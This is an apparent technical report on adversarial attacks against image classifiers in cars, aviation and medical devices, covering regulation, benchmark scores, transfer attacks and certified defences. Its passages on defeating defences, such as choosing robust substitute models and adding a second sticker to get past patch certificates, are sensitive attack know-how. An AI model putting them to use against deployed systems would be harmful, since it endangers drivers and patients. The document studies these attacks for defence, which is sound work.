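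Medical images usually reach a classifier as files on a hospital network. An attacker who gets into the network can edit pixel values directly, so a small perturbation budget describes this attack better than it describes stickers on a road sign. Ordinary security also helps more here, because a digital signature can reveal changes made to a scan after it was signed, though not changes made before.

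In the US, the binding rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and list the software components. The section does not mention machine learning, so it covers adversarial examples only by implication.

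The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states its expectations in non-binding guidance. Its guidance on device cybersecurity, revised in June 2025, recommends threat modelling and penetration testing. It also recommends judging a security risk by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, since past data can't give a reliable probability of attack. This addresses the mismatch between safety and security analysis more directly than the car standards do.

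The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists "model evasion" among the threats a manufacturer should consider, along with poisoned data and stolen models. In model evasion, someone crafts or modifies inputs to make a model classify them wrongly. The guidance does not specify an attack to test with or a robust accuracy to reach. A manufacturer could follow the draft by explaining how it controls access to the images, without measuring how the classifier behaves when that control fails.

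Article 15 of the EU AI Act will add a binding duty that also refers to adversarial examples, and it will cover most AI software that helps doctors diagnose serious conditions.

### Numerical thresholds

None of the three sectors appears to set a numerical threshold for adversarial robustness.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial inputs | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Implied | Manufacturer and approval authority |
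| EU rule on self-parking cars | Binding | Implied, for information from outside the car | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, not in force | Implied by the human-driver standard | Mainly the manufacturer, in its safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not mentioned in its scope | Developer |
| EASA concept paper on AI | Guidance | Implied by stability and security objectives | Applicant, subject to EASA's agreement |
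| Section 524B (US medical devices) | Binding | Implied | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft from January 2025 | Named | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review |
| AI Act, Article 15 (medical devices) | Binding from August 2028 | Named | Manufacturer, unless a standard does |

Only the medical device documents name adversarial inputs, although the best-known physical attacks are on road signs. This is probably because the medical documents deal specifically with AI, while Regulation 155 dates from 2020 and focuses on connected electronics.

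Safety engineers use numerical targets for some failures. For the most dangerous hazards in a car, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one random hardware failure in 100 million hours. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because they can use past data to predict how components wear out. Attacks have no comparable rate, so a regulator could not simply apply these figures to altered road signs.

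Requiring the same robust accuracy of every car would also be a mistake, because manufacturers could meet the requirement by choosing an easy threat model. A regulator could specify the test instead. For example, the authority that approves a self-parking car could give an independent team a copy of the car and a month to design altered markers, and refuse approval if any marker made the car drive towards a person. The EU rule already lets the authority set the pass criteria, so it could try this without a new law.

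## What scores on small image benchmarks show about deployed systems

Most published robust accuracy scores come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a camera on a car or at a border. A developer with no official threshold to meet may be tempted to cite one of them instead.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually resize to 224 by 224 pixels. RobustBench ranks models on both datasets under white-box attacks, with L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Its ImageNet test uses 5,000 photographs.

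### Defences that failed under better attacks

Researchers needed a common test because so many published defences had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of the nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. According to a table in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under these attacks, and the other kept 55%. Four of the six were meant to work alongside adversarial training, which these tests left out.

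Many of the failed defences disabled the attack without correcting the classifier. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the right one a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1, and converts these scores into a probability of 88% for the right label. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier still chooses the same label for every image, but the probability of the wrong label falls to about 10^-87. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction in which to change the image.

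Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make a standard attack much more effective. They combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment for each new model:

1. A gradient search that chooses its own step size.
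2. The same search with a loss that stays the same when someone multiplies all the scores, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. A search for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. A search that changes random square blocks of the image and sees only the model's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The last attack doesn't use gradients, so it can reveal a model that seems robust only because its gradients are not useful to an attacker.

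Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the one in the original paper, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which is more than the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes models on which the test tends to be unreliable: those that have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. These rules keep out many false defences, but also some real ones. For example, a classifier that adds random noise to its input, as Giri and colleagues' malware detector does, is ineligible even if the noise helps.

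The ranking also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for that model. One network's accuracy was 71.28% against AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% after adding attacks prepared on the network it was built from.

The other reason researchers use small images is that training on them takes less computation. The ten-step attacks common in adversarial training make each round of training take about nine times as much computation, and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes the computation required as an obstacle to training larger models. On CIFAR-10, a university group has enough computing power to try many ideas and discard the bad ones.

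### The leading scores

These were some of the scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest robust accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Largest model by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
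| MeanSparse, an addition to that model (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Mądry and colleagues originally reported 46%, so their claim has held up much better than most from that period. MeanSparse led the ranking under AutoAttack until someone tried an attack that accounted for its added component.

The ranking has hardly changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reports that the newest model on any of its four main leaderboards dated from 2024. The highest ImageNet score in the study, 62.12% with a clean accuracy of 78.80%, also belongs to a MeanSparse model. That score may also be too high, because stronger attacks lowered two of the method's CIFAR-10 scores by 2 and 3 points.

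All of these scores are upper bounds. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) introduced an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack in 95 of 105 comparisons. That count does not show how large the differences were, but it is a good reason not to treat 73.71% as exact.

### Scaling and its limits

The leading model came from an attempt to find out whether more computing power would solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted formulas to the results. In the simplest case, with artificial images as good as real ones, the loss is

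L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but E stays the same. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicted a ceiling of about 90%. Reaching that ceiling would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time, compared with somewhat over 10^21 operations for the 73.71% model.

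To explain the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team label the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Without these images, the model scored 79.49% and people scored 96.46%.

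This is useful evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change what a tiny picture shows, even though the budget was chosen on the grounds that it would not. It is weak evidence about human robustness, because the sample was only three colleagues and the attacks were aimed at the network. Attacks aimed at people might have fooled them more often. The two estimates of 90% could also agree partly by luck.

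No model on the leaderboard had beaten the 73.71% score by April 2026. That fits the prediction of slow progress, but researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark. The estimate of 10^30 operations also assumed 2024 training methods, so a better method could make it obsolete.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest why progress is difficult. They repeatedly started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed a cat. With a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. If the images that a network accepts as cats fill almost all of the space of possible images, any photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

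Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted images that varied in fewer directions, but even the best accepted images that varied in far more directions than real photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness probably requires closing this gap. However, the gap may be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause. A fragile network accepts noise after only a tiny change, so the accepted images stay noisy and vary in almost every direction.

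### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without stating what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench. The last two columns give the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The final column covers only the 90 models whose exact architecture also had a published result without adversarial training.

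| Test | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

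Comparing models with the same architecture better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. But a buyer can choose any model, so the larger gap between the best ordinary model and the most robust model matters too. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies are 99.5% and 93.68%, or 50 and 632 errors per 10,000 ordinary pictures.

If all errors are equally bad and the ordinary model fails on every attacked picture, these two models break even when about 7% of pictures are attacked. The break-even point is similar in the comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce.

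The averages include old and unusual models, such as one that is 54.77 points behind the best ordinary model because its developers trained it for provable robustness. But even the ten most robust models on ImageNet are 13.06 points behind on average, compared with 5.85 on CIFAR-10. A developer who relied on CIFAR-10 alone would probably underestimate the loss of accuracy.

### From tiny pictures to full-size ones

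Adversarial training works on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the leading models on both use it. This is good evidence that the method carries over to larger images. The basic weakness also carries over. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a standard ImageNet network accepted varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

Scores on small image benchmarks do not carry over to other datasets. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet is about 11 percentage points lower than the best on CIFAR-10, although the attacker may change each pixel only half as much. Larger images are only part of the reason, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes. CIFAR-100 helps to separate the two effects, since it has the same image size and limit on pixel changes as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 44.78%,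 so the number and similarity of the classes matter a great deal even when image size stays the same.

The top CIFAR-10 models are all built around WideResNets, a family of networks designed for small images, while the leading ImageNet models use newer designs called Swin and ConvNeXt. A developer choosing a network for a road camera would do better to start from the ImageNet ranking, then train and test the candidates on road signs.

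### From labelling pictures to finding signs

RobustBench ranks classifiers, but a car also needs a detector to find road signs. The stickers that fooled sign classifiers in 2017 did not fool standard detectors until the researchers redesigned them.

A benchmark attack is harder to resist than a sticker in that the attacker calculates a new change for every picture, while a sticker has to keep working as the car approaches. But if the car stores a sign after a single detection, the sticker may only have to mislead it in one frame, which makes the benchmark attack easier to resist in that respect.

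Average accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose each model is tested on 100 altered stop signs, with 20 frames of each sign. Model A misclassifies 6 scattered frames of every sign, so its accuracy is 70%. Model B classifies 80 signs correctly in every frame but misclassifies the other 20 in every frame, so its accuracy is 80%. Model B ranks higher even though it never recognizes 20 of the signs, and model A recognizes every sign in 14 of its 20 frames.

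None of the leaderboard results can be used to distinguish these two patterns, because each test image shows a different object. Developers need to test video of the same altered sign from many distances and count each approach to the sign, rather than each frame, as one trial.

### From pixel noise to stickers, light and text

The CIFAR-10 scores do not cover changes as large as a sticker can make. A sticker that covers a fifth of a 32-by-32 picture and changes every value there by half the brightness range exceeds the usual budgets by far, at 16 times the L-infinity budget and about 25 times the L2 budget.

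Training a model to resist small changes to images sometimes also helps it resist kinds of change it did not see in training. Croce and colleagues cite several papers that found this, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar benefit for ordinary disturbances. But the benefit can disappear when the attacker has more freedom, as it did when Gilmer and colleagues defeated a digit classifier by altering the background.

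Even fairly subtle attacks can fall outside what a model has learned to resist. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) limits the patterns an attacker can add to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and reports that the attack is highly effective even against defended models.

The benchmark is least relevant to attacks that use pulsed light or printed commands. The right response to a pulsing lamp may be to reject the frame, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. A model that follows a printed command has already read the image correctly, so a higher score for resisting pixel noise is no reason to expect better behaviour.

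### From full knowledge to realistic access

RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, but most attackers do not have the parameters of a car's camera software. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests whether models that resist white-box attacks also resist attackers who know less about the model. It uses ImageNet, a perturbation budget of 4/255, and attacks that either transfer from other models or query the target.

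Simple adversarial training greatly reduced the success of black-box attacks. LGV, a transfer attack, succeeded 90% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 network but only 3% of the time against an adversarially trained one. The success rate of TREMBA, which combines substitute models with queries, fell from 90% to 4%. The strongest black-box attack on the trained network, the square-block search from AutoAttack, succeeded 16% of the time. A white-box attack on the same network succeeded 44% of the time, so the white-box score greatly understated its resistance to black-box attacks.

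Models that were more robust under AutoAttack were generally more robust against these attacks too. One exception was a model that combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second among those tested under AutoAttack, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, yet seven of the attacks succeeded more often against it than against older models with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made the model more vulnerable, because the attackers had prepared their images on ordinary networks.

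This matters to buyers because combining the two kinds of network is also one of the best ways to preserve clean accuracy. The combined models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have the smallest shortfall in Bunzel's comparison, a little over 4 points below the best ordinary model. If the ImageNet result applies to them, their higher accuracy may come with weaker protection against the attackers they are most likely to face.

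Among the four best models that used only adversarial training, larger networks did better against AutoAttack but no better against the other attacks. Small differences near the top of the ranking are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist attackers who don't have its parameters.

These success rates are also low partly because the attacker prepared the attacks on poorly chosen substitute networks. When Djilani and colleagues used robust substitutes instead, one attack's success rate against a leading model rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, and another's rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. But robust substitutes made the attacks less successful against an ordinary target.

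In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a study of 181 models and nine attacks, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found that attackers did best when the substitute and target models were both defended or both undefended. Earlier studies that used only undefended substitutes had underestimated the damage to accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

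Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a developer can gain some security by not revealing whether a model is defended. The gain may be small, because an attacker can prepare images for both defended and undefended models and try them all on a rented car. Anyone can also download robust models from RobustBench to use as substitutes. A developer who wants to rely on secrecy should therefore test with both robust and ordinary substitutes, and should keep the white-box score as a guide to what happens if the parameters leak or the company publishes them, as Google did with Gmail's file router.

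### From a model to a system

A system's failure rate under attack depends on the classifier and on everything around it:

chance of system failure = chance the classifier fails × chance nothing else catches the error

Suppose attacks fool classifier A 30% of the time and classifier B 40% of the time. If the rest of the car's system corrects half of A's errors but 90% of B's, attacks make the car fail 15% of the time with A and 4% with B. This could happen if A tended to confuse one speed limit sign with another, while B mistook signs for objects that could not be there according to the car's map.

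Robust models can also disrupt the rest of a system because their confidence tends to be lower. Croce and colleagues found that these models are significantly underconfident. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust models typically have 60% to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary models. If a car acted only on outputs with at least 90% confidence, a more robust classifier could make it ignore many signs that the classifier had read correctly. The developer could lower the threshold, but would then have to test for false alarms again.

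There is probably no general way to convert a model's score into a system's failure rate, because the share of classifier errors that cause system failures depends on the product. The four cars in Wang and colleagues' tests responded differently to the same stickers. The developer of a particular car or border camera can measure this share by feeding the classifier's errors into the complete system, and should use errors an attacker would choose.

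### What a low score, a high score or a new ranking can support

A low score is the most informative result, because every successful attack is an example of the defence failing. If a new defence scores close to zero on CIFAR-10, its developers have no basis for claiming that it will protect larger images against stronger attackers. Small benchmarks let developers discover this with little effort, before anyone builds the defence into a product. The leaderboard includes four published defences with robust accuracies below 2%.

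A low score under a small perturbation budget matters most for deployed classifiers whose input files attackers can edit directly, such as medical scans on a hospital network. It is less conclusive for a road camera, because an attacker with a sticker cannot adjust every pixel independently. The camera could fail the benchmark and still resist most stickers, but the developer would need to show this with sticker tests, since they could no longer make the easiest argument for robustness, a good benchmark score.

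A high score shows only that the known attacks usually failed on those test images within that budget, and that the training method is worth trying elsewhere. Another model trained the same way may not be equally robust on road signs, let alone make a car safe. Even the best CIFAR-10 score is not high by the standards of a safety case. The attacker succeeds, or the model was already wrong, on more than a quarter of the images, whereas the illustrative stop-sign requirement allowed attacks using each altered sign to succeed on fewer than 5% of approaches.

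The rise from 44% to 74% since Mądry and colleagues' model is real progress on this threat model, because both scores have held up under years of attacks. The 0.6-point gap between the top two models doesn't justify choosing one over the other. With 10,000 test images, each score has a margin of error of nearly 1 point at 95% confidence. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a new attack could easily reverse their order, as one did for MeanSparse.

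## What a robustness certificate guarantees

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for every input within its stated distance, whatever search method the attacker uses. A requirement for proof would therefore stay valid when someone publishes a new attack, which is much of the appeal of the formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

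### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

The most direct way to certify a classifier's answer is to follow a whole range of inputs through the network. A program called a verifier starts with the values each pixel may take, works out the range of every number in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for each output score. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change to the image can alter the answer.

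These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a tiny network takes two brightness values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The second layer adds the two results and subtracts 0.7, and the network outputs "stop" if the total is positive. Adding the ranges gives a total between −0.1 and 0.7, so the verifier can't rule out a wrong answer. But x₂ cancels out, and the true total is 2x₁ − 0.7, which is never below 0.1, so the network is robust even though this method fails to prove it.

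Better verifiers track how the numbers inside the network depend on each other, or split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. The extra work limits the size of network they can handle. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of certification research, describes the time and memory needed as infeasible for complex models or inputs with many values. These verifiers suit a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as one that advises pilots, much better than a large one that reads camera images.

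### Networks with a limited rate of change

Designers can instead build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly. A network f is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

With L2 distances, this gives a certificate straight from the output scores:

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The √2 accounts for an attacker who lowers the top score and raises the runner-up at the same time. If L is 1 and the top score leads by 0.9, the radius is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64.

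Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but if each of ten layers can double a change, the product is 1,024 and the certified radius shrinks about a thousandfold. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, much as rotating a photograph leaves the distances between its points the same. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the layers in this form throughout training and moves information across the image by simple shifts. This reduced the computation needed for training enough to build a network with 2 billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million or fewer.

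### Randomised smoothing

A third method works with almost any existing classifier. Like Giri and colleagues' malware detector, it classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer stays the same for any change with an L2 size below

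R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof works because noise blurs the difference between nearby pictures. If an attacker makes a small change, the noisy copies of the altered picture are nearly as likely to have come from the original, so the vote can't shift far. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier whose vote would shift furthest, and showed that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

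With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

In practice the exact value of pA is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If 90 of 100 copies get the winning label and the certificate is allowed to be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, the radius is about 0.38. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get that label, the radius is about 0.61 at the same error limit.

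Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more copies. The second point is weak, because with the same 9,000 votes, reducing the chance of error to one in a million would lower the radius only to about 0.60. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended little on the chosen error rate.

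Abstention matters more for a vehicle, because an attacker could force a car to brake if it brakes whenever its classifier abstains. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker can cause this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The certificate rules out a wrong label within that radius but does not rule out abstention.

### How small the radius is

A change of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image, moves each value by about 2.9/255. On a 224-by-224 image, which has 150,528 values, it moves each by only 0.4/255. The table compares the 0.64 change with larger ones.

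| Change | L2 size |
|---|---|
| Radius in the example | 0.64 |
| Every value of a 32-by-32 image changed by 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Every value of a 224-by-224 image changed by 4/255 | 6.1 |
| A sticker that changes 5% of the larger image's values by half the brightness range | 43 |

The second and third rows show the usual L-infinity budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The certificate in the example covers neither budget, and the sticker is 68 times too large for it.

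Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger picture stays recognizable under more noise, which allows a larger σ. As a rough example, averaging each 7-by-7 block of the 224-by-224 image would shrink it to 32 by 32 and reduce the noise sevenfold. A classifier that did this could use σ = 3.5 and certify a radius of about 4.5, which is again 2.9/255 per value. But it would lose fine detail, and the sticker would still be almost ten times too large for the certificate to cover.

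### Recent scores

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents a version of randomized smoothing in which one smoothed network chooses the noise level for each image and another classifies it. The table compares the paper's results for this method and for ordinary smoothing with LipNeXt's.

| Method | Test | L2 radius | Accuracy with no change allowed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
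| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Dual smoothing | ImageNet | 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% |

LipNeXt's 22.4% is well above the 14.2% of an earlier Lipschitz network, but LipNeXt has about 40 times as many parameters. Smoothing still certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt at the same radius, though part of its lead may come from the large off-the-shelf classifier and denoising model it uses.

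Dual smoothing does slightly worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at radius 1, but it can certify larger radii. With a fixed σ of 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 1.6 even if every copy gets the same label, so certified accuracy at radius 2 is zero, compared with 17.0% for dual smoothing.

The main drawback of smoothing is that it is slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds with their own method, whereas a Lipschitz network produces its certificate in a single pass. A smoothed classifier can answer faster if it doesn't calculate a radius. Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image using 100 noisy copies, but it abstained 12% of the time.

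### Street scenes in real time

Driving requires more than one label per image, so a car can use semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Lipschitz network for this task in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* and tested it on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

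The certificate gives an upper limit on how many correctly classified pixels an attacker can make wrong with one change to the picture. Each of these pixels has its own certified radius, and the attacker has to divide a single budget among them. The program sorts the pixels from least to most robust and adds up the squares of their radii until the total exceeds the square of the budget. If three pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12 and the budget is 0.06, the attacker can make at most two wrong, because 0.03² + 0.04² is less than 0.06² but adding 0.12² takes the total above it.

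The Lipschitz network was guaranteed to label at least 81.8% of pixels correctly under any perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.1, and at least 77.3% at up to 0.17. It took about 0.1 seconds per image, while smoothing took about a minute per image to certify 83.1% and 84.8%. Of the two methods, only the Lipschitz one is fast enough that a moving car could use it.

The budgets are very small, though. On a picture with over 3 million values, an L2 change of 0.17 can change about 1,900 of them by one brightness level, or one of them by 43 levels. The percentage also doesn't show which pixels are safe. A distant pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 40 wide fills 0.4% of the picture, so the network could mislabel the whole person and still meet the guarantee.

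Massena and colleagues instead calculated a certificate for selected pixels, using a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. At a budget of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61.2% of polyp pixels. At 0.3, the limit was 87.1%. These guarantees would give a surgeon little reassurance, but they are much more informative than an average over the whole image.

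### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random numbers generated from a seed, so changing the seed produces a slightly different network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten on pictures of frost on Mars, changing only the seed. For each network, they then tried to certify 100 pictures with a leading verifier, allowing up to five minutes per picture.

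The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of pictures the verifier certified at an L-infinity budget of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. For the frost networks, the standard deviation of this share was 11.8 points at one budget and between 4.9 and 6.3 at the other five. The percentage of heads in 100 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 5 points, so much of the variation in those five cases might disappear with more test pictures, but the variation among the digit networks is far too large to explain this way.

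Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements, including LipNeXt's 8-point gain on ImageNet, are unconvincing because the researchers did not report how much their results vary between random seeds. It is fair to ask for that information, but Le and Cao did not train their own networks to be certifiable, and they tested each on only 100 images. LipNeXt is trained directly for large certificates, so its results may vary much less.

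A certificate is a proof about one particular set of parameters, so the variation doesn't invalidate one that a developer already has. But the developer can't carry the score over to a retrained network, even if the accuracy is unchanged, and has to certify the new network separately.

Rounding threatens the proof itself more directly. Sun and colleagues checked their mathematics by computer in the proof language Lean, but a network runs on hardware that rounds its numbers. Le and Cao cite a set of tests designed to expose rounding errors, in which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong. A safety case should therefore identify the program and hardware that produced the certificate, as well as the theorem.

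### Certificates for patches

A certificate against stickers limits the area of the change instead of its L2 size. Suppose an attacker can put one square patch, up to 32 by 32 pixels, anywhere on a 224-by-224 picture and fill it with any pattern. The defender makes many copies of the picture and blanks out a different square in each, choosing the squares so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. The copy with the patch covered is identical to the clean picture with the same square blanked out.

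This allows a warning rule. If a clean stop sign is labelled "stop" in every blanked copy, any patch that changes the classifier's output to "speed limit" will leave at least one copy labelled "stop", and the disagreement triggers a warning. The proof holds for every pattern inside the patch, including those far outside any practical L2 radius.

The rule gives no guarantee for a picture that the classifier mislabels when part of it is blanked out. HiCert (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*) also issues a warning when the classifier has low confidence in its label for any copy. This extends the guarantee to pictures where some copies get the wrong label, as long as the classifier has low confidence in those labels.

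With a patch covering 2% of each ImageNet picture, the simple rule certified 69.3% of pictures and gave false warnings on 16.0% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. At one setting, HiCert certified 82.0%, just below the classifier's clean accuracy of 82.5%, but gave false warnings on 48.6%. At a stricter setting, it certified 82.4% and gave false warnings on 83.4%. As with malware detectors, the certified percentage means little without the rate of false warnings. A luggage inspector might tolerate warnings on half of all harmless items, but a car could not slow down for half of all signs.

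Other methods are designed to recover the right label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) blanks out up to four squares at once and looks for a label that further blanking doesn't change. It certified 57.8% of clean ImageNet pictures against a 16-by-16 patch, which covers 0.5% of the picture, and 39.5% against a 32-by-32 patch. An earlier method, PatchCURE, certified 63.5% and 53.4%.

MRCert has an advantage after deployment, when an incoming image may already contain an adversarial patch. In a test with 16-by-16 patches, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the unprotected classifier. PatchCURE often recovered the correct label for these images but could not certify any of them.

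All these results assume a single square patch no larger than a stated size. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE and another leading method could not certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each covering less than 5% of the image. The 2017 stop sign had several separate stickers. An attacker allowed to cover 20% of a sign that fills the picture could use a square about 100 pixels wide, far larger than the patches in these tests. A requirement based on a patch certificate therefore needs a justification for the size and number of patches it allows, because otherwise an attacker can defeat it by adding a second sticker.

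### Stable answers can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with the same vote share, which would receive a certificate every time but be useless.

A classifier's answer can have a certificate even if the classifier has confidently misread a sign or someone has altered the image. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from published certified accuracy because they know the true labels, but those labels aren't available to a car on the road.

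A certificate computed on an altered picture proves that the attack did not change the label, provided the attacker's budget is no larger than the certified radius. The original picture must then lie within the radius of the altered one, so the classifier would have given both the same label. That label may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for an attacker with a known limit. A sticker of size 43 exceeds a radius of 0.64, so the certificate does not show whether the sticker changed the label.

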